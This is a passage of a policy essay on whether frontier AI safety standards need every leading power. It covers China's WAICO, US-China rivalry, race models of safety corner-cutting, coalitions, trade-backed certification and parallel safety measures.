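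Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. By mid-August the total was 38. In early November, China became the first country to ratify the agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said on 9 November that China was still working to get the organization operating, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for Xinhua, the state news agency, in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

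Xi Jinping said at WAICO's founding summit that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). Yet China proposed WAICO, hosts it and was the first to ratify it. Xi also promised 5,000 training places over five years, which gives poorer governments a reason to join whatever they think of its rules. China's 2023 initiative called for an international body under the UN, but the Chinese business magazine Caixin described WAICO as a push to shape the rules outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

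A state can host an organization without controlling it. The UN is based in New York and often takes positions the United States opposes. The World Bank, in Washington, is a more worrying precedent, because all its presidents have been American citizens. Control depends on who appoints the staff, who provides the funding, and whether members can adopt a rule that the founder dislikes. The suspicion that WAICO will serve Chinese policy is reasonable but unproven, because the organization is too new to have a record on any of these points.

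Some governments have acted on that suspicion. India signed the BRICS statement in Rio but stayed out of WAICO a year later. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article, suggests security concerns and India's other alignments as possible reasons, and warns that India may lose influence over AI rules. The American government went further. Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026), named after the American-led coalition to secure supplies of AI models, chips and minerals, reports that in August it was drafting a letter to 35 countries that had signed up to American AI initiatives, warning them that they could not also join China's framework. Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) confirmed that countries joining both the American and Chinese frameworks would lose their place in the American one. A government that wanted only to discuss safety in Shanghai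 would have to consider the risk to its chip supply.

China's own doctrine may be a bigger obstacle to a serious standard. In a position paper for a UN meeting in July 2026, the government argued that countries should respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and that each may choose its own path in developing AI. This is a good argument against an American standard, but it works equally well against foreign inspectors in a Chinese data centre or any common rule that a member finds inconvenient. A WAICO that took the doctrine literally could offer advice and training but could not tell a member that its companies' tests were inadequate.

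### A fair process and a strong rule

The more governments have to agree, the more likely they are to settle on something that none of them minds. The UN advisory body on AI is a mild example. It found a serious gap in AI governance and recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a fund to help poorer countries and a small UN office, among other things. It also discussed an international AI agency with its own powers, but decided not to recommend one for now. Its recommendations are useful, but none would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

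WAICO may be heading the same way. When China first proposed it, the diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. In November 2026 Guo emphasized practical cooperation and building the global South's AI abilities. Many members probably want this. A country with few data centres and no frontier developer has more to gain this year from cheap access and trained engineers than from a rule about model weights. An organization that represented such countries faithfully would spend most of its effort on access, which would be hard to call illegitimate but wouldn't produce a frontier safety standard.

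Defenders of inclusive processes reply that governments keep rules they helped to write. This is partly true, but a state can also adopt a rival's rule when the rule is easy to keep and good for its own safety, as China did when it accepted human control over nuclear weapons. Helping to write the rules probably matters more for burdensome ones, such as a limit on training, where a government needs some assurance that the terms weren't written to hold it back.

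None of the three arguments shows that every leading AI power must join. Thirty middle-sized countries could write a standard together without the United States or China, and it would not be a single state's standard. The legitimacy argument even counts against the most commonly proposed alternative, a bargain between Washington and Beijing, since that would leave out nearly 200 countries and most of the world's population. Someone who thinks that both powers must be in the agreement needs to argue separately that a power outside it could do enough harm to make the others' precautions useless.

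## The case that every leading AI power must take part

Xue Lan put this argument briefly on Sanders's panel in April 2026, when he said that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". According to Pekingnology's transcript, he said that American, Chinese and other scientists should therefore develop safety standards together. His institute's own text of the remarks, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (Institute for AI International Governance, 2026), also includes a call for emergency protocols. He rejected the idea that the United States and China are racing each other, because a disruptive invention could put companies from another country at the frontier. An agreement among today's leading powers would therefore have to allow for new ones.

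Sanders recalled that Reagan and Gorbachev, though hostile to each other, both understood that a nuclear war would be bad for their own side. "Losing control of this technology is not a good thing for China," he said, and it would not be good for the United States either. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought a danger this large gives countries a reason to cooperate "even if they don't trust each other at all". In his view, whoever builds superintelligence first will be the first to lose control of it. He expected that once security officials on both sides understand this, neither government will want to build it or let anyone else do so.

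Some people with careers in American national security also favour cooperation. Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent who served twice on the National Security Council staff, and Mark Beall, who once directed AI strategy at a Pentagon AI centre, went to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 with the researcher Karson Elmgren. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), the three wrote that AI presents risks "neither country can manage alone" and called cooperation on them "a strategic choice" rather than a concession.

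This argument is mainly about compliance, because Xue Lan would be satisfied if laboratories were safe, even if their government had not written or signed anything.

Researchers often put the same idea in economic terms by calling AI safety a "global public good", a benefit that no country can keep from others or use up by enjoying it, such as a stable climate. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a meeting in Venice where Chinese and Western scientists used the idea. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, explain why markets supply too little of it. A company that spends money on safety bears the whole cost, but everyone benefits, including competitors who spent nothing. They also see a risk in the label. Responsibility now falls fairly clearly on the leading developers and their governments, and calling safety everyone's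 job could make it easier for them to do less.

### Harm that crosses borders

The first argument for including every leading power is that one country's AI can cause harm in others. A criminal in one country can use a model from a second to attack a hospital in a third. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it anywhere. If developers lost control of an AI agent with internet access, national borders would do little to contain it.

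The closest comparison is with public health. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett uses the example of SARS, a severe respiratory disease that broke out in China in late 2002. Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret, so other countries could not protect themselves, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. China broke no rule, because the international health regulations of the time required governments to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. A standard for reporting AI incidents could fail in the same way if a serious incident occurred that was not on its list.

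Barrett also quotes a World Health Organization warning that no country can keep out drug-resistant microbes, however carefully its own doctors prescribe. This is nearly Xue Lan's sentence applied to medicine. Countries can still reduce the damage with good public health, much as a bank can repair its software before an attack, but the danger from abroad remains.

Many of the harms AI causes stay within one country. A faulty diagnostic tool in a Canadian hospital injures Canadian patients, and Canada can ban it whatever China does. The argument that every leading AI power must take part because harm crosses borders is strongest for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and quite weak for most of what national regulators deal with every day.

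### Pressure from a rival outside the rules

A power that doesn't take part can also make the others less careful. Blomquist and colleagues describe the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. A government might accept slower AI development for safety if its rival did the same. If it expects the rival to use the time to build offensive weapons or gain an economic advantage, it will be reluctant to slow down.

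Krueger told Sanders's panel that "what about China?" is now the most common reply he hears when he argues for slowing down AI development. He thinks it is an excuse, because the United States has never seriously asked China to stop alongside it. He may be right, but the worry still affects policy. Trump postponed his May 2026 order because he wanted to protect the American lead.

Developers can also move their work to countries with lighter rules, a risk that Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". Barrett describes the equivalent for pollution, where tighter limits in some countries raise their industries' costs, production shifts to countries without limits, and emissions there increase. If a laboratory moved from a strict country to a lax one, the strict country would lose both the business and its control over the risk.

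This pressure exists only where a safety measure puts a laboratory at a disadvantage. Guarding model weights barely slows a laboratory down, but one that pauses a training run for six months loses substantial ground to any rival that keeps going.

Barrett's solution to a prisoner's dilemma between two countries is an agreement that takes effect only when both ratify it and that each keeps only as long as the other does, so neither risks being the only one bound. Each country's threat to stop complying if the other cheats is credible, because it would have every reason to carry it out. The threat is weaker with many members, since abandoning the agreement to punish one cheat would also hurt every country that had kept it. This supports the case for including all leading AI powers, because there are so few of them. Making the agreement depend on every member's participation would be hopeless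 with 190 states but may be realistic with two or three, provided each can tell whether the others have cheated.

### Five types of shared good

Whether a standard needs every power depends on how the powers' contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished three rules for this in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Under summation, the usual rule, the benefit is the total of everyone's efforts. Under the weakest-link rule, it equals the smallest effort, as on a low-lying island where each household builds its own stretch of dike and the sea comes in at the lowest point. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest effort, so one good contribution is enough for everyone.

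In his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett called these three types weakest links, aggregate efforts and single best efforts, and added mutual restraint and coordination. Mutual restraint requires countries not to do something, and coordination requires them to do the same thing. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that applied his scheme to AI, gives the non-use of nuclear weapons as an example of restraint and standards for measuring time as an example of coordination. The main safety standards for AI fit the five types roughly as follows.

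| Safety standard | Type of good | Effect of one absent leading power |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing better tests and safety techniques | Single best effort | Small, if whoever invents them shares them |
| Testing models before release | Sum of efforts | Its own models stay untested, but the others' tests still help |
| Guarding model weights | Weakest link among developers with equally capable models | One leak can put the ability within anyone's reach |
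| Reporting incidents | Sum of efforts | The others lose its warnings but keep their own |
| Shared terms and severity scales | Coordination | The others can still use them with one another |
| Limits on military use | Mutual restraint | The others may abandon their own limits |
| Limits on development | Mutual restraint, and weakest link if one system could cause a worldwide disaster | It may defeat the purpose |

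Blomquist and colleagues classify some of these tasks differently. They treat writing testing standards together as a sum-of-efforts problem, and basic safety and monitoring in every country that develops or uses AI as a weakest-link problem. The second classification seems too broad. An unmonitored laboratory with a mediocre model is much less dangerous than one at the frontier, whereas a single remaining case of smallpox anywhere would have meant that the disease had not been eradicated.

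The European Code's exemption for models weaker than an open-weight one fits the weakest-link rule, since guarding them no longer achieves much.

Techniques are the easiest case in principle, because one country can pay for a discovery and everyone can use it, provided that country is willing to share. Blomquist and colleagues point out that research on aligning models, or getting them to pursue the goals their makers intend, often also makes the models more capable, so a government may treat it as a strategic secret. They think rivals can more safely share testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms.

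Incentives also differ between the types, which complicates the usual talk of weakest links. Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. A household that neglects its dike floods its own home, so it can't free-ride on its neighbours' work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in laboratory experiments and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule.

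Smallpox eradication fits the pattern. Barrett explains that once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong incentive to eliminate it too, because everyone could then stop vaccinating. Some countries were too poor to do it alone, so others helped pay. The extra effort cost about $100 million in total and saved roughly $1.35 billion a year, in 1967 dollars.

A leading AI power that refuses a safety standard can usually afford to comply, but stays out because it hopes to gain an advantage over those inside. If it believed that its own carelessness would bring it disaster, as Tegmark hopes, it would have a self-interested reason to comply, just as the last country with smallpox had reason to eliminate the disease. If it believes it can probably avoid disaster and win something large, it faces a prisoner's dilemma.

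### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of this temptation. In the model, n teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score wins.

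Only the winner's choice affects the outcome. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. An American official who thought Chinese dominance in AI was as bad as a catastrophe would have an enmity of 1, as would a Chinese official who thought the same about the United States.

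Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Taking first place from a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and loss are equal, at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, they keep complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

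If all capabilities are public, what counts is the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to accept a safety level of s − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The leader can therefore afford precautions up to s = Δ/e before the second team finds it worthwhile to attack the lead. With μ set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

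| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger, except when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own ability. With μ, the relative importance of skill, at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among five is rarely weak. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, and they mention agreements that would let teams escape the equilibrium.

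Surprisingly, in the model, keeping teams ignorant of their own and their rivals' capabilities is never more dangerous than letting them know, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take chances. This is a problem for anyone who wants governments to exchange test results to build confidence. But the model only covers knowledge of capabilities, and inspectors who checked only whether a rival was keeping its precautions would provide a different kind of information.

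The formula for public capabilities also supports Bessent's side. A leader with a large enough advantage can take full precautions and still win, so a bigger American lead could make the race safer, provided the United States used that lead to take more precautions. Under the same formula, a leader with a narrow advantage over a hated rival has very little room for caution.

Armstrong and colleagues don't work out what happens if only some teams accept a safety standard, but we can do so from their assumptions in the simplest case, with two teams, μ and e both at 1, and no knowledge of capabilities. If one team commits to complete safety, the other does best with a safety level of about 0.82, because it can then win two races out of three while taking little risk. This cuts the risk of disaster to about 12%, from 50% when neither team commits. But the committed team wins only a third of the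 time, and it could raise its expected payoff from 0.33 to 0.43 by secretly lowering its safety to about 0.70. The free team would respond by cutting its own safety further, and if both kept adjusting, they would end up back at 0.5 each, with a 50% risk of disaster.

The 12% therefore lasts only as long as the careful team resists the temptation to take less care. This is the best theoretical reason for including the other team in the agreement too.

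The model leaves out a lot by assuming that there is a single race with a single winner, that every team has the same enmity, and that every precaution slows a team down. It also assumes the cross-border harm that Xue Lan described. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, a disaster reduces every team's payoff to zero, whoever caused it. In *To regulate or not* (2019), another model in which careless developers move faster, the risk falls only on the careless developer. A power that stayed out would then mostly endanger itself, and the others would have much less reason to insist that it join.

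Researchers disagree about whether the threat of a bigger shared disaster makes cooperation easier. Tegmark expects it to, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which rivals deploy early however large the catastrophe, because the winner gains so much that neither will accept coming second. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sides with Tegmark, arguing that racing isn't in a country's own interest, partly because racing makes its opponents more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

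Much of this disagreement is about the value of winning. In the Armstrong model, winning is worth s × e. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, s is close to zero whatever precautions a team takes, so winning is worth almost nothing and teams have little reason to race. Governments that believed this would find it fairly easy to agree on restraint, but those that think their own laboratories could probably keep control will be tempted to race. They are also the governments that most need a rival's promise before they slow down.

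### An illustration with three powers

In practice, several countries run powerful systems at the same time, and each adds its own risk, whereas the race model has only one winner. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three powers has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster if it follows a safety standard and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Suppose also that the three risks are independent and that a disaster anywhere harms everyone.

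If all three comply, the chance of getting through a year safely is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97.0%, which leaves a 3.0% risk of disaster. With two complying the risk is 11.8%, with one it is 19.8%, and with none it is 27.1%.

Two powers acting without the third thus cut the risk by more than half. This contradicts the strict version of the argument, that a standard fails if even one leading power stays out. That would be true only if the two powers' precautions achieved nothing.

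In the example, roughly five sixths of the 11.8% risk still comes from the absent power. Even if the other two reduced their own risk to zero, the total would fall only to 10%. They would do better to help the absent power improve, even a little. Cutting its risk from 10% to 5%, whether or not it signs, would bring the total to 6.9%.

The gap widens over time. If the same odds held for ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 26% with full compliance, 71% with two powers complying and 96% with none. A partial agreement would be worth having in the first year, but it would be reckless to rely on it for a decade.

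If the two compliers fear falling behind the third power and let their safeguards slip until each has a 5% risk, the total rises from 11.8% to 18.8%. That is still well below 27.1%, but much of the benefit is lost. This competitive pressure also makes the third power's participation much more valuable. Bringing it in lowers the total risk by 8.8 percentage points without the pressure and by 15.8 points with it, assuming the others then restore their safeguards.

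These results depend on the invented inputs. An absent power whose models were well behind the frontier might carry less risk than the compliers, and one disaster could be much smaller than another. But in this example, whether a standard requires all three powers depends on its aim. Two powers can reduce the danger without the third, but they can't keep the yearly risk below 5%, whatever they do.

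Most of the standards now in use have the more modest aim. Testing and incident reporting do some good in any country that adopts them. Barrett notes that countries will usually supply a little of an ordinary public good on their own, since the first steps cost almost nothing, and then stop too early. A wider agreement would help with the expensive steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that "coalitions" should usually deal with AI risks, rather than single companies or countries, and it doesn't require universal membership.

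When a single failure would be enough to cause the harm a standard is meant to prevent, everyone capable of causing that harm must comply. If a superintelligence that nobody could control would be a disaster for the whole world, a ban on building one must cover every country able to build it. Standards for securing model weights need nearly the same level of participation, because one theft could be enough to spread a dangerous ability. But this applies only to developers whose models have that ability, and only until someone publishes an equivalent model.

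Because standards of this kind need every leading power, the most reluctant one has a lot of influence over the terms. Hirshleifer described each contributor to a weakest-link good as having a veto over the total. If the United States and China both know that an agreement is worthless unless both join, either can hold out for weaker limits or for concessions on another issue, such as chips.

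## The case for starting with fewer states or with parallel measures

A reluctant power can hold out for better terms only while the others insist on waiting for it. Some proposals would have a few states adopt a standard first and give outsiders reasons to join later, while others would have each state or company take precautions without waiting for anyone else to sign.

### Coalitions of willing states

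The most established coalition is a network of government institutes that study how to test advanced AI. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China was not included, which *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls unfortunate.

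Around the network's launch, some members tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Two institutes may report different scores for the same system if one lets it reason for longer. The network finished its first guidance on this problem in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, the guidance covers how independent testers should choose benchmarks, keep their settings comparable, and test a model hard enough to find out what it can do.

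In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. But *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the Trump administration avoids the term "safety". The new name therefore probably made it easier for the United States to stay. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, announced in February that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

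The network produces testing methods but doesn't require members to test a model or hold one back. China's absence therefore does little harm, since Chinese testers can still read and use the guidance. But China is also organizing its own testers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a Chinese state research institute called on organizations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools. If the two groups' methods diverge, each may give little weight to a good result from the other.

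Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that the United States lead a coalition of countries to shape international AI rules. They did so at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reported that Amodei's plan included access to frontier models and a chip trade that excluded China. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing". Mark Carney, who in January had warned against having to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers, agreed that the United States could lead the coalition.

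The lunch produced no binding commitments, but the leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to American models (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). Europeans had an urgent reason to want one, because Washington had cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models five days before the lunch. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued at the lunch that sharing models was in the "mutual interest" of both sides (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). A government that fears losing access to the leading country's models is badly placed to complain that its safety rules are weak.

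Middle powers could start without the United States or China, but they have little computing power to bargain with. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves roughly 10% for everyone else. The middle powers' rules also differ in nearly everything except the subjects they cover, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Seventeen of the twenty define which AI they mean, but only the EU and South Korea do so with a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself. Most of the rest use a written description or the type of content a model produces, so a model could fall under one country's rules and outside its neighbour's. If these countries agreed on a definition, they could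 make a common test a condition of sale, and developers might well prefer that to taking a separate test for each country.

Any of these coalitions may become a bloc. The American-led Pax Silica group had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, and Washington was soon preparing to make countries choose between its framework and China's WAICO. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defined alone, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Amodei's coalition would begin by denying China chips, so it is hard to see how it could later persuade China to adopt its standards. The institutes' testing methods have a better chance of spreading, because anyone can use them without joining a group.

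### Certification backed by trade

To put pressure on outsiders, a coalition needs something to withhold from them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes withholding trade, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify the states that met them, and members would refuse certain trade with uncertified states. The plan does not cover military AI.

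The organization would certify a state's oversight, not individual companies or models. It would check that the state had put the standards into law and was able to enforce them, while national regulators inspected the laboratories. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a state would have to license three things:

- the development and release of models trained with more than about 10^24 operations
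- companies that train models on a large scale
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips

Both Washington and Beijing would want to keep foreign inspectors away from their laboratories' technical secrets, and this division of labour would do that. A small country without its own experts could ask the organization to monitor its companies.

Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified state. They could also stop exporting specialized chips and models to that state. In the strictest version, a member must write these bans into its own law to keep its certificate. Treaty members usually hope others will bear the cost of punishing a violator, but under this rule a member that kept trading with the violator would risk losing its own certificate.

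Countries outside the regime would join to keep their customers and chip supply, and this incentive would grow with each new member. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that the regime could begin with "just a few major players". The plan is partly modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created to fight money laundering and which publishes lists of countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with the task force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though Trager and colleagues note that its effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

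They also think the bans could survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization. Its rules allow restrictions to protect life or health, provided they aren't disguised protectionism and no milder alternative is reasonably available. A ban based on an agreed international standard would be easier to defend than one a single government had invented.

The plan would work much better against a small country than against China. Chinese factories supply much of the world's goods, and the more AI they use, the more of those goods members would have to give up under the import ban. The threat to withhold chips would also put less pressure on China, because the United States already restricts sales there. Trager and colleagues expect that a certificate would be necessary but probably not sufficient for buying advanced AI technology, so China could meet every standard and still get no better chips.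 Border controls also can't easily stop people from downloading an open-weight model.

The United States might not qualify either, because its order of June 2026 disclaims mandatory licensing, which the sketch requires. China, which requires AI services to register, might come closer to a certificate. Trager and colleagues fear that if a market as large as America's stayed out, or joined and then left, others would drop the stricter version too.

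Certification is a good way to deal with laboratories that move abroad to escape regulation. A country that attracted them with lax rules would lose access to the members' markets, and few small countries could withstand that loss.

### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that the United States and China can currently make binding agreements "with real teeth". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he recommends "AI safety in parallel". Each government would adopt precautions because its own security depended on them, regardless of what the other did. The two governments would then warn each other about new threats and share methods for dealing with them.

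One purpose of the exchange is to make both countries' systems safer. The countries might compare ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operator's control. These discussions are delicate because knowing how to test for an ability can be close to knowing how to build it. Sheehan suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. If it would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should want even an adversary to have it.

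The other purpose is to let each side see what the other is doing. A government that knows nothing about its rival's precautions will assume there are none, which gives it a reason to cut its own. Sheehan doesn't expect American and Chinese officials to believe each other's promises, but he thinks that in a long technical conversation they can tell whether their counterparts understand a risk and have worked on it. That is useful but much weaker than verification, because a government can understand a risk and still decide to take it.

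MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in July 2026, want a similar exchange between government experts. They would start with a short list of risks: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. The agenda would exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to stop publishing open-weight models. They cite as precedent the 2024 Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. In their account, Biden and Xi negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each already wanted human control for his own country's sake.

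Sheehan also rules out trading safety measures for chips. He thinks safety work takes sustained effort, and that a government that did it only as a concession would do it badly. His argument is plausible for research but less so for a simple limit, which a reluctant government can comply with as well as an eager one.

Some Chinese experts have similar expectations. According to AI Safety in China, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and proposed narrower steps, including technical exchanges on testing and "joint or parallel" exercises for AI emergencies.

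### How much already runs in parallel

The United States and China already have some similar safeguards. The comparison below draws on Asia Society, Sheehan, Tanner and colleagues, and Tech Policy Press's *How the US and China can step back*.

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before release | Voluntary early access for the government, and testing agreements with five companies | Compulsory registration and security assessments for generative AI services |
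| Dangerous abilities | Classified tests, mainly of hacking ability | An official framework, updated in September 2025, that covers cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear misuse and loss of control |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Company pledges | Compulsory |
| Access to the strongest models | An export-control order that cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026; the more capable one, Mythos 5, came back only for approved users | A move towards keeping the most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users |
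| Company commitments | Published safety policies at the leading laboratories | A risk framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and a 2024 safety pledge by the developer Zhipu AI |

American states have added their own binding duties. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed turning this and similar laws in New York and Illinois into federal rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

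The resemblance between the two systems is partly superficial. China's early rules were meant to preserve the state's control over online information, so a Chinese security assessment and an American hacking test may look for different things. The models' safeguards also differ. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority* cited an evaluation which found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 refused requests to make biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Exchanging methods could narrow this gap.

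Siddiqui and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of what the two countries say they want. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, official standards, and companies' policy papers and model reports. Researchers read them in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or form of governance they discussed. Two researchers then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and settled differences by discussion.

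| Overlap | Risks | Forms of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems that fail in unusual conditions; decisions nobody can explain | Testing models; simulated attacks; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
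| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; limits on data or computing power; pilot schemes |

Agreement was strongest on ordinary product quality and only moderate on the dangers that worry frontier researchers. A Chinese draft standard from 2024 mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft removed the reference. One Chinese safety benchmark covered hazardous chemicals, but listed them under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American documents focused instead on how much a model would add to what a would-be weapon-maker could already find on the internet.

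These findings are already out of date, and the two countries have changed in different directions. The American sample relied heavily on Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked. China's 2025 framework covers weapons and loss of control, so the overlap on those subjects may now be greater. The study compared texts, and similar wording doesn't show that regulators enforce similar rules, but it does suggest where to begin. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments discuss tests for dangerous abilities and ways to keep advanced models from non-state groups, while standards bodies work on commercial product safety.

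### Where self-interest runs out

Parallel action suits precautions that barely slow a laboratory down, such as guarding model weights. It does very little to bring about a long pause in training, because a country may be willing to pause only if its rival does too.

Companies have managed short pauses on their own. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new model by six weeks, and that OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable model in September 2026 after several security incidents. Both cases show that a company's fear of its own system can outweigh its fear of a competitor for a while, but they provide little evidence about a pause of a year or more.

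Some Americans want to go beyond parallel measures. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who favours agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the pace of development in their talks. But according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, China may see such a deal as a covert way to contain its rise, and it hesitates to offer the transparency that arms control needs. Sheehan himself accepts that parallel safety "might well prove insufficient". It is limited to what the two governments will accept today and leaves the most demanding precautions for later.

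### Limits agreed among laboratories

The laboratories have the same problem with each other. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The statement said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary.

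On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the laboratories agree on limits among themselves. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted to cap how far AI may surpass people and to raise the cap as safety techniques and human abilities improved. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each new threshold. "This is a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make," they wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). They did not explain who would enforce the cap and gave governments no role, whereas hours earlier Amodei had called for legislation to slow frontier development.

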